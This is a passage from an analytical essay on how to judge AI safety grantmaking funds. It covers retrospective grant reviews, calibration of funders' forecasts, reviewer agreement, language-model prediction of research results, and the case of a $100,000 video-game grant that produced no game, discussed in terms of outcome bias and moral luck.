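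In reply to a critic of one of the fund's media grants, the same manager agreed that the fund should publish more reviews. He said it had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results, and that he was looking for a better approach. He did not say what was wrong with the reviews. The critic claimed to have found many worse cases, including video makers who had produced barely any content and researchers who had published nothing. The manager offered to check the critic's list against the fund's internal progress reports, which donors could not see. He added that these reports had rarely shown good results for speculative advocacy grants, though the fund had made few such grants.

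A fund that depends on donations also has little to gain from publishing its failures while other funds publish only successes. When Sempere's 2021 review came out, the head of EA Funds welcomed it and suggested paying $2,000 for any independent review that readers rated highly enough, whatever it concluded, so as not to reward people for saying what the funds hoped to hear. At $100 an hour, $2,000 would pay for less than an hour on each of the 23 grants.

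### Outside reviews of the funds

Donors who can't inspect individual grants may rely on someone who has inspected the fund. After its 2023 review, Giving What We Can gave half of its catastrophic-risk budget to the Long-Term Future Fund and half to a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. It found no clear reason to prefer one fund to the other.

Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, acknowledged that such a review could establish little. Longview gave him full or partial access to its reasoning on six past grants or investigations, and he saw only one project that it had considered thoroughly and then not funded. Some documents had key points removed. Giving What We Can had itself started the fund in 2022 and written its public reports, and it stepped back from that work partway through the review. Townsend and his colleague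 had limited expertise in the field, and he noted that experts often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm.

He mainly assessed whether Longview had a sensible process and followed it, which was reasonable for a fund about a year old. This is evidence about the fund's decisions before their results were known, but a fund can pass such a review without anyone knowing what its grants achieved.

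Giving What We Can has not evaluated a small-grants fund in AI safety in any later round. The three programmes in *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* worked on global health and animal welfare. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* covered two organisations in global health and wellbeing, and listed both 2023 funds among the next priorities. Before Giving What We Can could return to them, both funds announced that they were closing. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that in 2026 Giving What We Can approached eight candidates that work on catastrophic risks. Only one was available and ready, and it funds work on nuclear weapons policy.

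The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to a review, probably in early 2027. Giving What We Can does not think its 2023 conclusions apply to the new fund, because the team is different. Caleb Parikh gave a similar reason for closing the Long-Term Future Fund instead of handing over its name. He thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. If so, a review of old grants mainly helps people decide whether to trust those grantmakers again, for example at Lightcone Commons, where some of them will help allocate money.

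### What a fair sample would require

A reviewer would have to start from a complete list of grants, including private ones, and choose from it at random. The Long-Term Future Fund is a good candidate because it has finished all but its last round and has made more than 820 grants. Sempere's 2021 review covered less than 3% of them. Spending a working day on each of 100 grants, at $100 an hour, would cost $80,000, about 0.2% of what the fund gave away.

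The reviewer would need to define a hit before looking at any results, and the definition would have to suit both a research paper and a change of career. Two people should then rate each grant separately and record their ratings before discussing them, so that readers can see how closely they agreed.

If five of the 100 turned out to be hits, the best estimate of the fund's hit rate would be 5%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%. That range would rule out some claims a funder or critic might make, but the sample would be too small to compare types of work. The fund's manager wanted separate reviews of technical research, governance, communications, field-building and several other areas, and seven categories would leave only about 14 grants in each. The reviewer should also search the whole list for very large successes, because a random sample would probably miss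 the one or two that matter most, and should report them separately from the sample.

Missing replies could make the estimate too imprecise to be useful. If 23 of the 100 grantees didn't answer, roughly the proportion in Alexander's updates, and nobody could find out what they had done, the share of hits could be anything from 5% to 28%. Choosing 50 grants and pursuing every one would be better than sending a form to all 820. To estimate what the grants added, the reviewer would also have to trace applicants who had narrowly missed the threshold. Publishing only totals would protect individuals and let the reviewer include the private grants.

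The grants also have to be old enough, and five years is a sensible minimum for those that support careers, given how small MATS was at first. By then the fund may have new managers and a different funding bar. Readers of Sempere's 2021 review made this point when they warned against applying its results to the fund of that year. A new fund can make the eventual review much easier if, when it pays a grant, it writes down what the money is supposed to achieve and asks the recipient for permission to get in touch again in five years. EA Funds plans to include private grants in the Transformative AI Fund's aggregate figures, starting with a first quarterly report before the end of 2026.

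## How well do grantmakers predict results?

Reviewers of old grants struggle to agree on what the work was worth, but they can more easily check whether a funder correctly predicted specific events, such as a grantee hiring staff or finishing a study. Open Philanthropy and GiveWell have published such checks. Open Philanthropy's figures cover all its programmes together, and GiveWell's are mainly about global health, so both sets of figures are only indirect evidence about AI safety grants.

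### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a grantmaker makes three forecasts about research stipends:

| Forecast | Probability | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first researcher posts a paper within a year | 80% | Yes (1) | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| The second finds a job in AI safety | 60% | No (0) | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Another team uses the third researcher's software | 10% | No (0) | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

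The Brier score is the average of the last column, 0.137. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects two skills. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions come true about 80% of the time. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. If half of a fund's grants reach their main milestone, a grantmaker who gives every grant a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help the fund choose between grants. A colleague who correctly gives half the grants an 80% chance and the other half 20% is just as well calibrated, and scores 0.16 instead of 0.25.

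### Open Philanthropy's 2,850 predictions

Open Philanthropy staff who recommended a grant could add predictions to their write-up, for example a 70% chance that the grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 of these predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, staff had marked 743 as true or false. Another 487 were overdue for scoring, and staff had left 115 unassessed for reasons such as vague wording or lack of time.

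| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 86 | 17% |
| 21–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 41–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 61–80% | 224 | 67% |
| 81–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 91–100% | 8 | 63% |

Staff were fairly well calibrated except when they were almost certain. Only five of the eight predictions above 90% came true. Eight is a small sample, but if each prediction had a 95% chance of coming true, three or more would fail less than 1% of the time. Prieto advised staff to lower their probabilities when they felt almost certain.

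A reader noticed smaller errors in the same direction at both ends of the scale. Prieto then fitted a line to the results and got a 95% interval of 0.77 to 1.00 for its slope, where 1 would mean perfect calibration. This suggests that the forecasts were slightly too extreme in general. That error differs from the over-optimism that comes from picking the highest estimates, because events that staff thought unlikely happened a little more often than they expected.

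The overall Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.250 for saying 50% every time. Prieto's workshop slides, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), split it into three parts:

miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217.

- **Uncertainty** depends only on the events. About half of them happened, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Someone who knew that rate and gave it as the probability of every event would get this score.
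- **Miscalibration** is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the rates at which events happened. A value of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about 6 percentage points.
- **Resolution** is subtracted because it improves the score. With these events it could have been as high as 0.25. A value of 0.037 is about what a forecaster would get by sorting the events into two equal groups, one in which 69% happen and one in which 31% do.

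Staff therefore had a roughly accurate sense of their own uncertainty, but they were not very good at telling which events would happen. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser thought people could become well calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, while better resolution would require research into each question. Most of the forecasts had taken seconds or minutes. Investigators may also have chosen questions they found especially uncertain, which would make high resolution harder.

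For comparison, untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21, and the community on the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.150. These forecasters answered different questions and could update their answers, so the scores are weak evidence of who is more skilled.

Long-range predictions were about as accurate as short-range ones. About half of all predictions were for two years ahead or less, and 13% were for four years or more. Distant events may still be harder to predict in general, since investigators chose their own questions and may have made long-range forecasts only about things that seemed predictable. Prieto also found no sign that staff were becoming more accurate with practice.

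### Marking one's own work

The study's main weakness is that the person who made a prediction usually also scored it. That person was normally the grantee's contact and often the only one who knew what had happened. How an investigator marks an unclear result can change the score a lot. If they gave an event a 70% chance, marking it true adds a squared gap of 0.09, while marking it false adds 0.49. At that level of confidence, marking about 60 of the 743 predictions generously would account for the whole advantage over chance.

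Investigators could also choose easy questions without meaning to. Open Philanthropy classified only 2% of the predictions as being about something bad, too few to test whether staff underestimated the chance that a grant would go wrong. The overdue predictions may differ from the scored ones too, since many belonged to active grants, whose predictions investigators would score only when considering a renewal. And Prieto formed his hypotheses after seeing the data.

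One reader suggested having a colleague read the write-up and choose the questions. Investigators could then no longer avoid the hard ones, and the answers would be more likely to matter to the decision. Prieto said Open Philanthropy was trying something similar but that it would be hard to expand. A colleague needs a lot of background to ask a good question, much of it is confidential, and investigators have little time to explain it.

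Coefficient Giving, as the organisation is now called, says its grantmakers still often make such predictions, but it does not appear to have published newer accuracy figures. In March 2026 it closed its Forecasting Fund, which had paid for forecasting research and tools, though it still makes key forecasting grants through other programmes. The 2022 study remains the best evidence about a major AI safety funder, but it doesn't show how accurate the AI safety staff were. Predictions in a quarter of the organisation's programme areas were no better than chance, and Prieto did not name those areas.

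### What GiveWell changed

GiveWell (2017) began recording numerical forecasts as an experiment and had not yet decided how often to revisit them. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. Events that staff considered unlikely happened slightly more often than predicted, and likely ones slightly less often. Events given a 10–20% chance had an average forecast of 17%, and 25% of them happened. This is the same mild overconfidence as at Open Philanthropy. GiveWell called its score reasonable but did not publish a Brier score.

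GiveWell learned more from the forecasts it couldn't score. In January 2022 it gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, its best estimate would be that a water-treatment programme was at least 6 to 8 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By then it had too little new data to update the estimate, so it couldn't score the forecast. GiveWell concluded that its staff and grantees were often too optimistic about how long things would take.

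It put its forecasts in a database and planned to review them every year. It also arranged training for researchers and offered a share of $2,250 in prizes to outsiders who left useful comments on selected forecasts. Separately, it began to compare the results of old grants with its original expectations, and has since published reviews of this kind for grants to New Incentives and Helen Keller International, which run health programmes.

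AI safety funders could make the same mistake about deadlines. If a funder predicts that a researcher will post a good paper within a year and it appears after 14 months, the forecast is false, although the funder was right about the researcher. Making separate forecasts for 12 and 24 months would show whether the work failed or was just late.

### How well reviewers predict scientific results

Science funders have far more data. Panels of scientists score applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and each application gets a percentile, with lower numbers being better. Li and Agha (*Big names or big ideas*, 2015) compared these scores with the publications, citations and patents that followed from more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. They controlled for each applicant's earlier publications and grants, institution, career stage and type of degree. A score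 one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, so the panels seem to have noticed something not obvious from an applicant's CV.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because by then the NIH seldom funded applications with worse scores. Within this group, the scores explained less than 1% of the variation in results. If you picked one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

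The two studies seem to conflict because they answer different questions. Li and Agha measured an average difference across a range that included some applications worse than the 40th percentile. Fang and colleagues asked how well scores could separate individual grants that were all good enough to fund. In their data, even among the top 20%, a score better by one standard deviation went with about 54 more citations on average, but the typical error in predicting one grant's citations from its score was about 600. The average difference is easy to detect across 100,000 grants, but it hardly helps a funder choose between two proposals.

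Applications funded despite poor scores often had their budgets cut, which may also explain some of that average difference. Neither study could show what rejected applicants would have achieved.

### Do reviewers even agree?

Reviewers who disagree about a proposal can't all be predicting its results well. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) cites Pier and colleagues (2018) as evidence that experts often disagree sharply. In the paper's own data on 2,267 British research proposals, the average correlation between two reviewers' scores was 0.24. The correlation was higher between members of the final panels, at 0.38, but they had already seen the reviewers' scores and comments.

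If the reviewers' errors are independent, the average of three such scores would correlate at about 0.49 with the average of another three. Raising the correlation to 0.8 would take 13 reviewers in each group. A fund that averages three managers' scores would therefore probably get quite a different ranking from another three equally qualified people.

How much reviewers agree depends on the scheme and on how good the proposals are. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites agreement of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement in a European Union research scheme. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers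 agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but 33–35% of the best ones, and pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

Disagreement among reviewers is hard to trace to a simple cause. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found that factors such as experience and expertise mostly had small effects. Some disagreement is useful, because a statistician and a biologist should notice different problems.

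Small AI safety funders, too, can probably reject hopeless applications fairly reliably, but they should not trust small differences in score between plausible ones. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted about 37% of its applications, a less selective group than the NIH's top 20%, so its scores may have separated grants somewhat better. Its managers also knew some applicants personally, which may have helped. But prediction may have been harder because many applicants had no research record and the result that mattered might be a career rather than a paper.

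Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the best 20% of applications and choose among them at random. An AI safety fund could hold a lottery like this for applications close to its threshold. This would save time on decisions that managers make poorly, and the applicants who lost the draw would show what similar people do without a grant. But a lottery among all good applications would be a mistake if managers can sometimes recognise an exceptional one.

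### Can language models do better?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI language model could read descriptions of two research ideas and predict which would do better on a set of standard tests. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 new pairs, while models without this training did no better than chance.

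The researchers also recruited 25 experts, and five of them judged each of 45 pairs. The experts' majority vote was correct on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the model on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, would have given 27 correct answers. The model's lead over the majority is impressive, but it is only seven pairs, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each judgement.

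In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got similar accuracy, 77.1%, from a much smaller model trained for the task. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 61.1% on the same test without special training. They did not compare either model with human experts.

Newer models can predict the results of some experiments without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted 82% of the time whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in results. But it underestimated the largest effects, which is a serious fault in a tool for finding hits. The study had no human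 baseline, so it can't show whether the model would beat an experienced researcher.

All these tasks are much narrower than assessing a grant. The models in Bansal and colleagues' study were given the existing code, its score and the exact change. A grantmaker may have only a two-page plan, which the applicant will probably revise, and must also judge whether the applicant can carry it out.

Models do less well on broader scientific questions. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and they predicted the results correctly 14–26% of the time, compared with about 20% for human experts. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the experiments they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. A funder could therefore ask advisers how predictable a result is before asking them to predict it.

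Thelwall and colleagues tested language models on real proposals. Their best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with an individual reviewer, slightly below the 0.24 between two reviewers. The model saw only two sections of each proposal, and confidentiality rules limited the researchers to fairly small models they could run offline, so the best current models might do better. The study measured agreement with reviewers, not what the research achieved. NIH reviewers are weak at ranking good proposals, and a model that imitated them perfectly would be equally weak.

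For now, the safest use of language models is probably a first screening. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes how the funder La Caixa uses models to flag weak proposals, and rejects a flagged proposal without a full review only if two human experts also consider it weak. For an AI safety fund, the main danger of such screening is rejecting an unusual proposal because both the model and a hurried reader misjudged it.

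### Predicting a paper is not predicting that it will matter

A grantmaker could predict every publication date correctly and still fund work that nobody uses. Open Philanthropy's published examples include a prediction that a grantee would hire analysts within three months and another that gave an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew a grant. These outcomes are worth knowing about, but both could happen without the grant doing any good. In his slides, Prieto warned that good foresight does not guarantee good decisions, partly because an event's probability is unrelated to its importance.

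The Brier score makes this worse when successes are rare. Imagine three forecasters who assess the same 100 proposals, two of which will be hits:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% for every proposal | 0.0200 |
| 2% for every proposal | 0.0196 |
| 20% for ten proposals that include both hits, 0% for the others | 0.0160 |

A funder that followed the last forecaster would fund both hits with ten grants instead of a hundred, so each dollar would achieve ten times as much. Yet that forecaster's Brier score is only 0.004 better than that of someone who dismissed every proposal. Brier scores are comparable only when the questions are similar, and all three scores here are far better than Open Philanthropy's 0.217 only because it is easy to predict that rare events won't happen.

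A hits-based funder should report its forecasts of major successes separately from its other forecasts. Forecasts of earlier steps are also useful, as long as those steps are connected to the reason for the grant.

### Writing a forecast that tests the reason for funding

A forecast is useful if the event it predicts is much more likely when the funder's reason is correct than when it is wrong. The probabilities below are illustrative and assume a researcher who is equally likely to be strong or weak.

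| Event | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Chance that the researcher is strong, if it happens | Chance that the researcher is strong, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher posts a paper within a year | 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |
| Another team builds on the work within two years | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

The grantmaker would give the paper an 88% chance of appearing and would usually be right, but would learn almost nothing when it appeared. The outcome in the other forecast, at about 18%, would usually not happen, but it would be strong evidence for renewing the grant if it did.

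The same test works for other kinds of grant:

| Reason for funding | Forecast that barely tests it | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The stipend will help an engineer become a researcher | He finishes his courses | Two years after the stipend ends, he has a paid job in AI safety research |
| A film will bring new people into the field | It gets 100,000 views | At least ten applicants to a named training programme mention it in the next year |
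| Nobody else will pay for the project | The grantee spends the money as planned | If the fund says no, the project has not started a year later |

The last forecast can be scored only when the fund rejects the project, so funders should make forecasts about rejected applications too. For the engineer, the fund might forecast a 35% chance of a research job with the stipend and 25% without it. The 10-point difference is the reason for the grant, but no single case can confirm it. Even with 100 funded applicants and 100 similar rejected ones, chance alone could move the measured difference by about 13 points in either direction. The fund can more easily check the 35% and 25% forecasts separately, which would at least show whether its managers are realistic about applicants' careers.

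Each forecast needs a date, a definition clear enough for a stranger to apply and, if possible, someone other than the investigator to score it. Three forecasts at five minutes each would add 15 minutes to the roughly three hours that the Long-Term Future Fund had available per application.

GiveWell provided a good example when it paid for outside forecasts, some of them about US government spending. It recorded a 20% chance that the forecasts would lead it to make at least one different grant decision by March 2026, rather than predicting that they would arrive on time or prove accurate.

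## Should the outcome change the judgement of a past grant?

In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 for a small company, Lone Pine Games, to develop and market a video game about the stop-button problem. An AI system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it once it is switched off, so it is hard to design one that lets people switch it off.

Almost two years later, the forum post *Review of Past Grants* (2024) reported no mention of the game online apart from the entry in the fund's own grants database. The company had released only one game, a city-building simulator called NewCity, in 2020, and stopped developing it in 2023. The post added that even a decent game might have achieved little, because Robert Miles had already explained the stop-button problem clearly in two videos from 2017. The same $100,000 could have saved the lives of 20 to 30 children or paid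 for cataract surgery for around 4,000 people.

The manager who had led the evaluation replied that the grant was bad in retrospect because the developer did not seem to have done much with the money, though a game might still appear. He said that results in this area vary enormously and that most early-stage ventures produce nothing. At market rates, $100,000 pays a competent software engineer for about two to five months. The fund had also made the grant when good projects were extremely hard to find and money was most plentiful, partly thanks to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. He said he probably wouldn't make the grant today, because it had produced no good product and because funding was now scarcer.

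A colleague at the fund was skeptical of educational games about catastrophic risks. He pointed to the "paperclips game", in which the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips. It attracted more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days and conveyed the ideas faithfully, but he knew of nobody who had started technical AI safety work because of it. The lead evaluator knew several people who had encountered safety ideas through the game, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

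Some readers thought these replies missed the point. One asked why it was so hard to say that the grant was a mistake when the fund made it, not only in hindsight. This reader argued that a fund that expects most of its grants to fail never has to call any of them a mistake, and so can't learn from its mistakes. The reader also thought the fund should have foreseen that paying for a game like this would damage the reputation of effective altruism.

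### Outcome, evidence and funding bar

People in this argument were often answering different questions. The table sorts their main points by what each one is about.

| Point | What it is about |
|---|---|
| No game had appeared after almost two years | The outcome |
| The company stopped developing NewCity in 2023 | Later events, which nobody could have known in 2022 |
| The company had released only one game, a city-building simulator | Evidence available in 2022 |
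| Miles had already explained the problem | Evidence available in 2022 |
| A very popular game on a similar theme had led to few known careers | Evidence probably available in 2022 |
| Money was plentiful and good projects were scarce | The funding bar |
| The money could have saved children's lives | The funding bar |

The missing game settles only the ex post question, and even the lead evaluator agreed that the grant looked bad on that score.

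Having plenty of money lowers a fund's bar for grants, so it is a reasonable defence if the fund estimated this grant's value sensibly and found it mediocre. But if a careful estimate of the expected value would have been $50,000, the grant was a mistake however much money the fund had. One commenter who defended the fund's general reasoning still guessed that this grant had fallen short of the fund's own 2022 standard.

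The comparison with saving children's lives is also about the bar, but mainly about the donor's bar. The fund had told donors it would spend their money on the long-term future, so it could not have paid for cataract surgery. Someone deciding whether to give to the fund could reasonably make the comparison.

That leaves the evidence available in 2022. Miles's videos made another explanation less valuable, but probably not worthless, because a game could reach people who don't watch YouTube lectures. One commenter guessed that the videos cut the value of further work by about 20%. I think the most damaging point against the grant came from another reader, who argued that a funder should usually be able to tell whether the developer will produce a game, even though nobody can predict whether it will become popular.

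If $100,000 buys only two to five months of an engineer's time, as the lead evaluator's remark about salaries suggests, it is easier to forgive the developer for finishing nothing. But the fund should then probably have doubted in 2022 that the budget would cover a finished and marketed game, unless the developer was willing to work for much less than the market rate.

The amount of checking the fund owed its donors depends partly on the size of the grant. Another manager argued that donors should not expect the kind of analysis GiveWell does, because the fund's average grant was about $40,000 and GiveWell's was over $5 million. Still, this grant was two and a half times the fund's average, and asking a few questions about the budget and the plan for finishing the game would have taken little effort.

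In his reply, the lead evaluator defended games as a medium but did not explain what had persuaded him about this developer. So the fund could plausibly have foreseen the failure, but the public record doesn't prove that it could.

### Experiments on outcome bias

Readers who know that the game never appeared may also judge the decision too harshly. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether people rate the same decision differently when they learn how it turned out.

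In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

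Across all the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher after a good result. The researchers asked eight of the students whether they should take the result into account, and seven said no but took it into account anyway. Four students believed they had ignored the results, but all four had given higher ratings after successes.

Physicians might know things that a story leaves out, so another experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and 40 participants rated his thinking on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, they rated it 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result of the gamble also affected their ratings when he turned it down and took the $200. They rated his thinking 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. People might similarly judge a funder more harshly for rejecting a project that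 later succeeds with someone else's money.

The original samples were small. Each student also saw both versions of a case, and some remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their plans in advance and repeated the heart operation case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The table compares the ratings, all on the scale from −3 to 3.

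| Study | Who decided to operate | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The effect size is the difference between the average ratings divided by their typical spread, and 0.8 or more is conventionally considered large. The original figures for these two cases are very imprecise, and they are hard to compare with the new ones because the design changed. The replication used only one story, but it leaves little doubt that results affect ratings of this decision.

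Some of this may not be bias by the participants' own standards, because most people in the replication thought they should consider the result. Only 44 said that they definitely or probably should not. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure, with an effect size of 0.64, though with so few people the true effect could be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Neither study included people who read no result, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

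Baron and Hershey suggested that knowing a result makes people pay more attention to the arguments that fit it. When a patient dies, the risk of surgery seems more important, and when a game never appears, readers think of reasons why a developer might not finish. They found some evidence for this in how people rated gambles and physicians' decisions to operate, but not in other medical cases, so it is at most part of the explanation.

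A related error, hindsight bias, makes people think an event was more likely once they know it happened. The experiments mostly ruled this out by stating the probabilities. The fund published no probability for the video game, so readers may have made both errors. They may have first decided that the failure was obvious in advance, then judged the decision even more harshly because the game failed.

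Other studies suggest that the problem extends to people who handle money or make decisions for a living. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which investment results affected people's trust in financial agents even when the results were due to chance alone. They also cite evidence that professional basketball coaches are more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when the loss was too narrow to be informative.

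### When a result is real evidence

The experiments don't show that donors should ignore results. Participants knew everything relevant that the physician or gambler had known, whereas a donor reading about the video game had seen neither the application nor the fund's assessment of it. Baron and Hershey acknowledged that a result can be fair evidence in such cases, because people may be able to infer from it something about what the decision-maker knew. They thought it reasonable for someone with no other information to suspect that a disaster such as a space shuttle accident began with a bad decision.

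Results can also inform later decisions. In their example, someone who draws cards from a deck of unknown composition learns about the proportion of red cards, but someone who draws from an ordinary deck and replaces each card learns nothing. Grantmaking is closer to the first deck, because nobody knows a funder's true hit rate.

How much one result should change our opinion of a funder depends on how much more often good funders get that result than bad ones. Suppose a funder is equally likely to be skilled, with a 10% hit rate, or unskilled, with a 2% hit rate. After one failure, the probability that the funder is skilled is

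(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 48%.

A failure barely changes the estimate of a funder's skill, because nearly all grants from both skilled and unskilled funders fail. A hit changes it much more, because it is five times as likely from a skilled funder as from an unskilled one.

| Complete record | Chance that the funder is skilled |
|---|---|
| No grants yet | 50% |
| One failure | 48% |
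| One hit | 83% |
| Twenty failures | 15% |
| One hit and 19 failures | 50% |
| Two hits and 18 failures | 84% |

One hit cancels out about 19 failures, so it is reasonable to praise a funder more for a success than we blame it for a failure, at least when hits are rare.

These figures assume that there are only two kinds of funder, that we know both hit rates, and that we can recognise a hit. If an unskilled funder's hit rate were 5% instead of 2%, one hit would raise the probability of skill only to 67%, and twenty failures would lower it only to 25%. The figures also depend on how common skilled funders are. If only one funder in ten were skilled, a first hit would raise the probability from 10% to 36% with the original hit rates.

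The grants must also succeed or fail independently, since twenty grants that fail because they share one unsound technical approach would reveal little more than a single failure. A funder that deliberately backs projects with lower odds of success than its rivals do will have fewer successes, even if it chooses well.

Most importantly, the figures hold only if we see the whole record. If a funder picks one hit from 100 grants to show its donors, that hit raises the probability that the funder is skilled only from 50% to 54%, because even an unskilled funder has an 87% chance of at least one hit in 100 grants. Critics can be selective too. Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants, worth $12.16 million, from January 2022 to April 2023. The video game took less than 1% of that money, and a critic looking for one embarrassing failure among 327 grants would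 have found one whether the managers were good or bad. The critic's claim to have found many worse cases would be stronger evidence if a fair sample of grants confirmed it.

A grant's failure to produce anything may be stronger evidence of careless evaluation than its failure to produce a hit. Suppose game developers chosen by a careful evaluator finish a game 80% of the time, and those chosen by a careless one finish 50% of the time. An unfinished game then lowers the chance that the evaluator was careful from 50% to 29%. If most such ventures collapse whoever chooses them, and the rates are instead 30% and 20%, the chance falls only to 47%. Much of the dispute between the lead evaluator and his critics is about which pair of rates is closer to the truth. The fund could get some evidence on this by counting how many of its other media grants produced what the applicants had promised.

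### What one failure can change

The lead evaluator could say without contradiction that the grant had been reasonable and that he would not make it again, because a failure can affect later decisions without changing the judgement of the first one.

The outcome should change the verdict on the 2022 decision only if it reveals something about what the fund knew or should have checked. For example, if the developer explained that the budget had never covered artwork, a reviewer could fault the fund for not asking about it. If the project had failed because the developer fell ill, the reviewer would have no reason to judge the decision differently.

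Funders can also learn about similar proposals from a failure, but usually not much. If ten earlier educational games had produced one hit, an eleventh game that failed would lower the observed hit rate from 10% to about 9%. The paperclips game may be more informative, because it was a success by ordinary standards. If even a game with hundreds of thousands of players changes few careers, a funder should lower its estimate for every proposal of this kind. A funder could easily check this by asking about the game in a survey of people who work on AI safety. The lead evaluator guessed that one or two respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey would have named it. The game came out in 2017, so a funder could already have used this argument against the grant in 2022.

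A failure should usually count most when the fund assesses the grantee's next application. Suppose half of developers are reliable and finish 80% of their projects, while the other half finish 30%. A developer the fund knows nothing about has a 55% chance of finishing. After one unfinished project, the chance of finishing the next falls to 41%, which is low enough to justify rejecting a borderline application.

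The reason a project failed also matters. One manager believed that this developer had put in the promised hours, which suggests a difficult project or a poor plan rather than dishonesty. Grantees send the fund progress reports every six months, and managers use them when the same people apply again. The fund often reserves the right to recover money if progress is unsatisfactory, but the manager was reluctant to use that right unless both sides had agreed beforehand what satisfactory progress meant. A reader suggested at least checking that the grantee had spent a reasonable amount of time on the work, perhaps 0.4 to 0.5 of a full-time year for $100,000.

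### Moral luck

Some people will still feel that the evaluator deserves more blame because the game never appeared, even if the decision was reasonable. In the 1970s the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed this kind of reaction as "moral luck". If two drivers are equally careless about their brakes and only one kills a child, we blame that driver more. Nagel thought this conflicts with another belief most of us hold, that people are to blame only for what they can control.

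If results matter to praise and blame in this way, a grantmaker whose project fails may owe donors an explanation, or feel a regret that a bystander would not. But this doesn't make the original estimate worse, and a funder still needs that estimate to decide what to do next time.

Baron and Hershey gave a more practical reason for punishing bad results more severely. It is often hard to find out what someone knew, and serious harm is a clue to how negligent they were. The same policy would work badly for hits-based grants. If managers were blamed for every failure, one who funded projects with a 10% chance of success would be blamed for about nine in ten of them, even if every grant was a good decision. Managers would soon learn to prefer safe projects of little value.

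### Judging the decision without knowing the result

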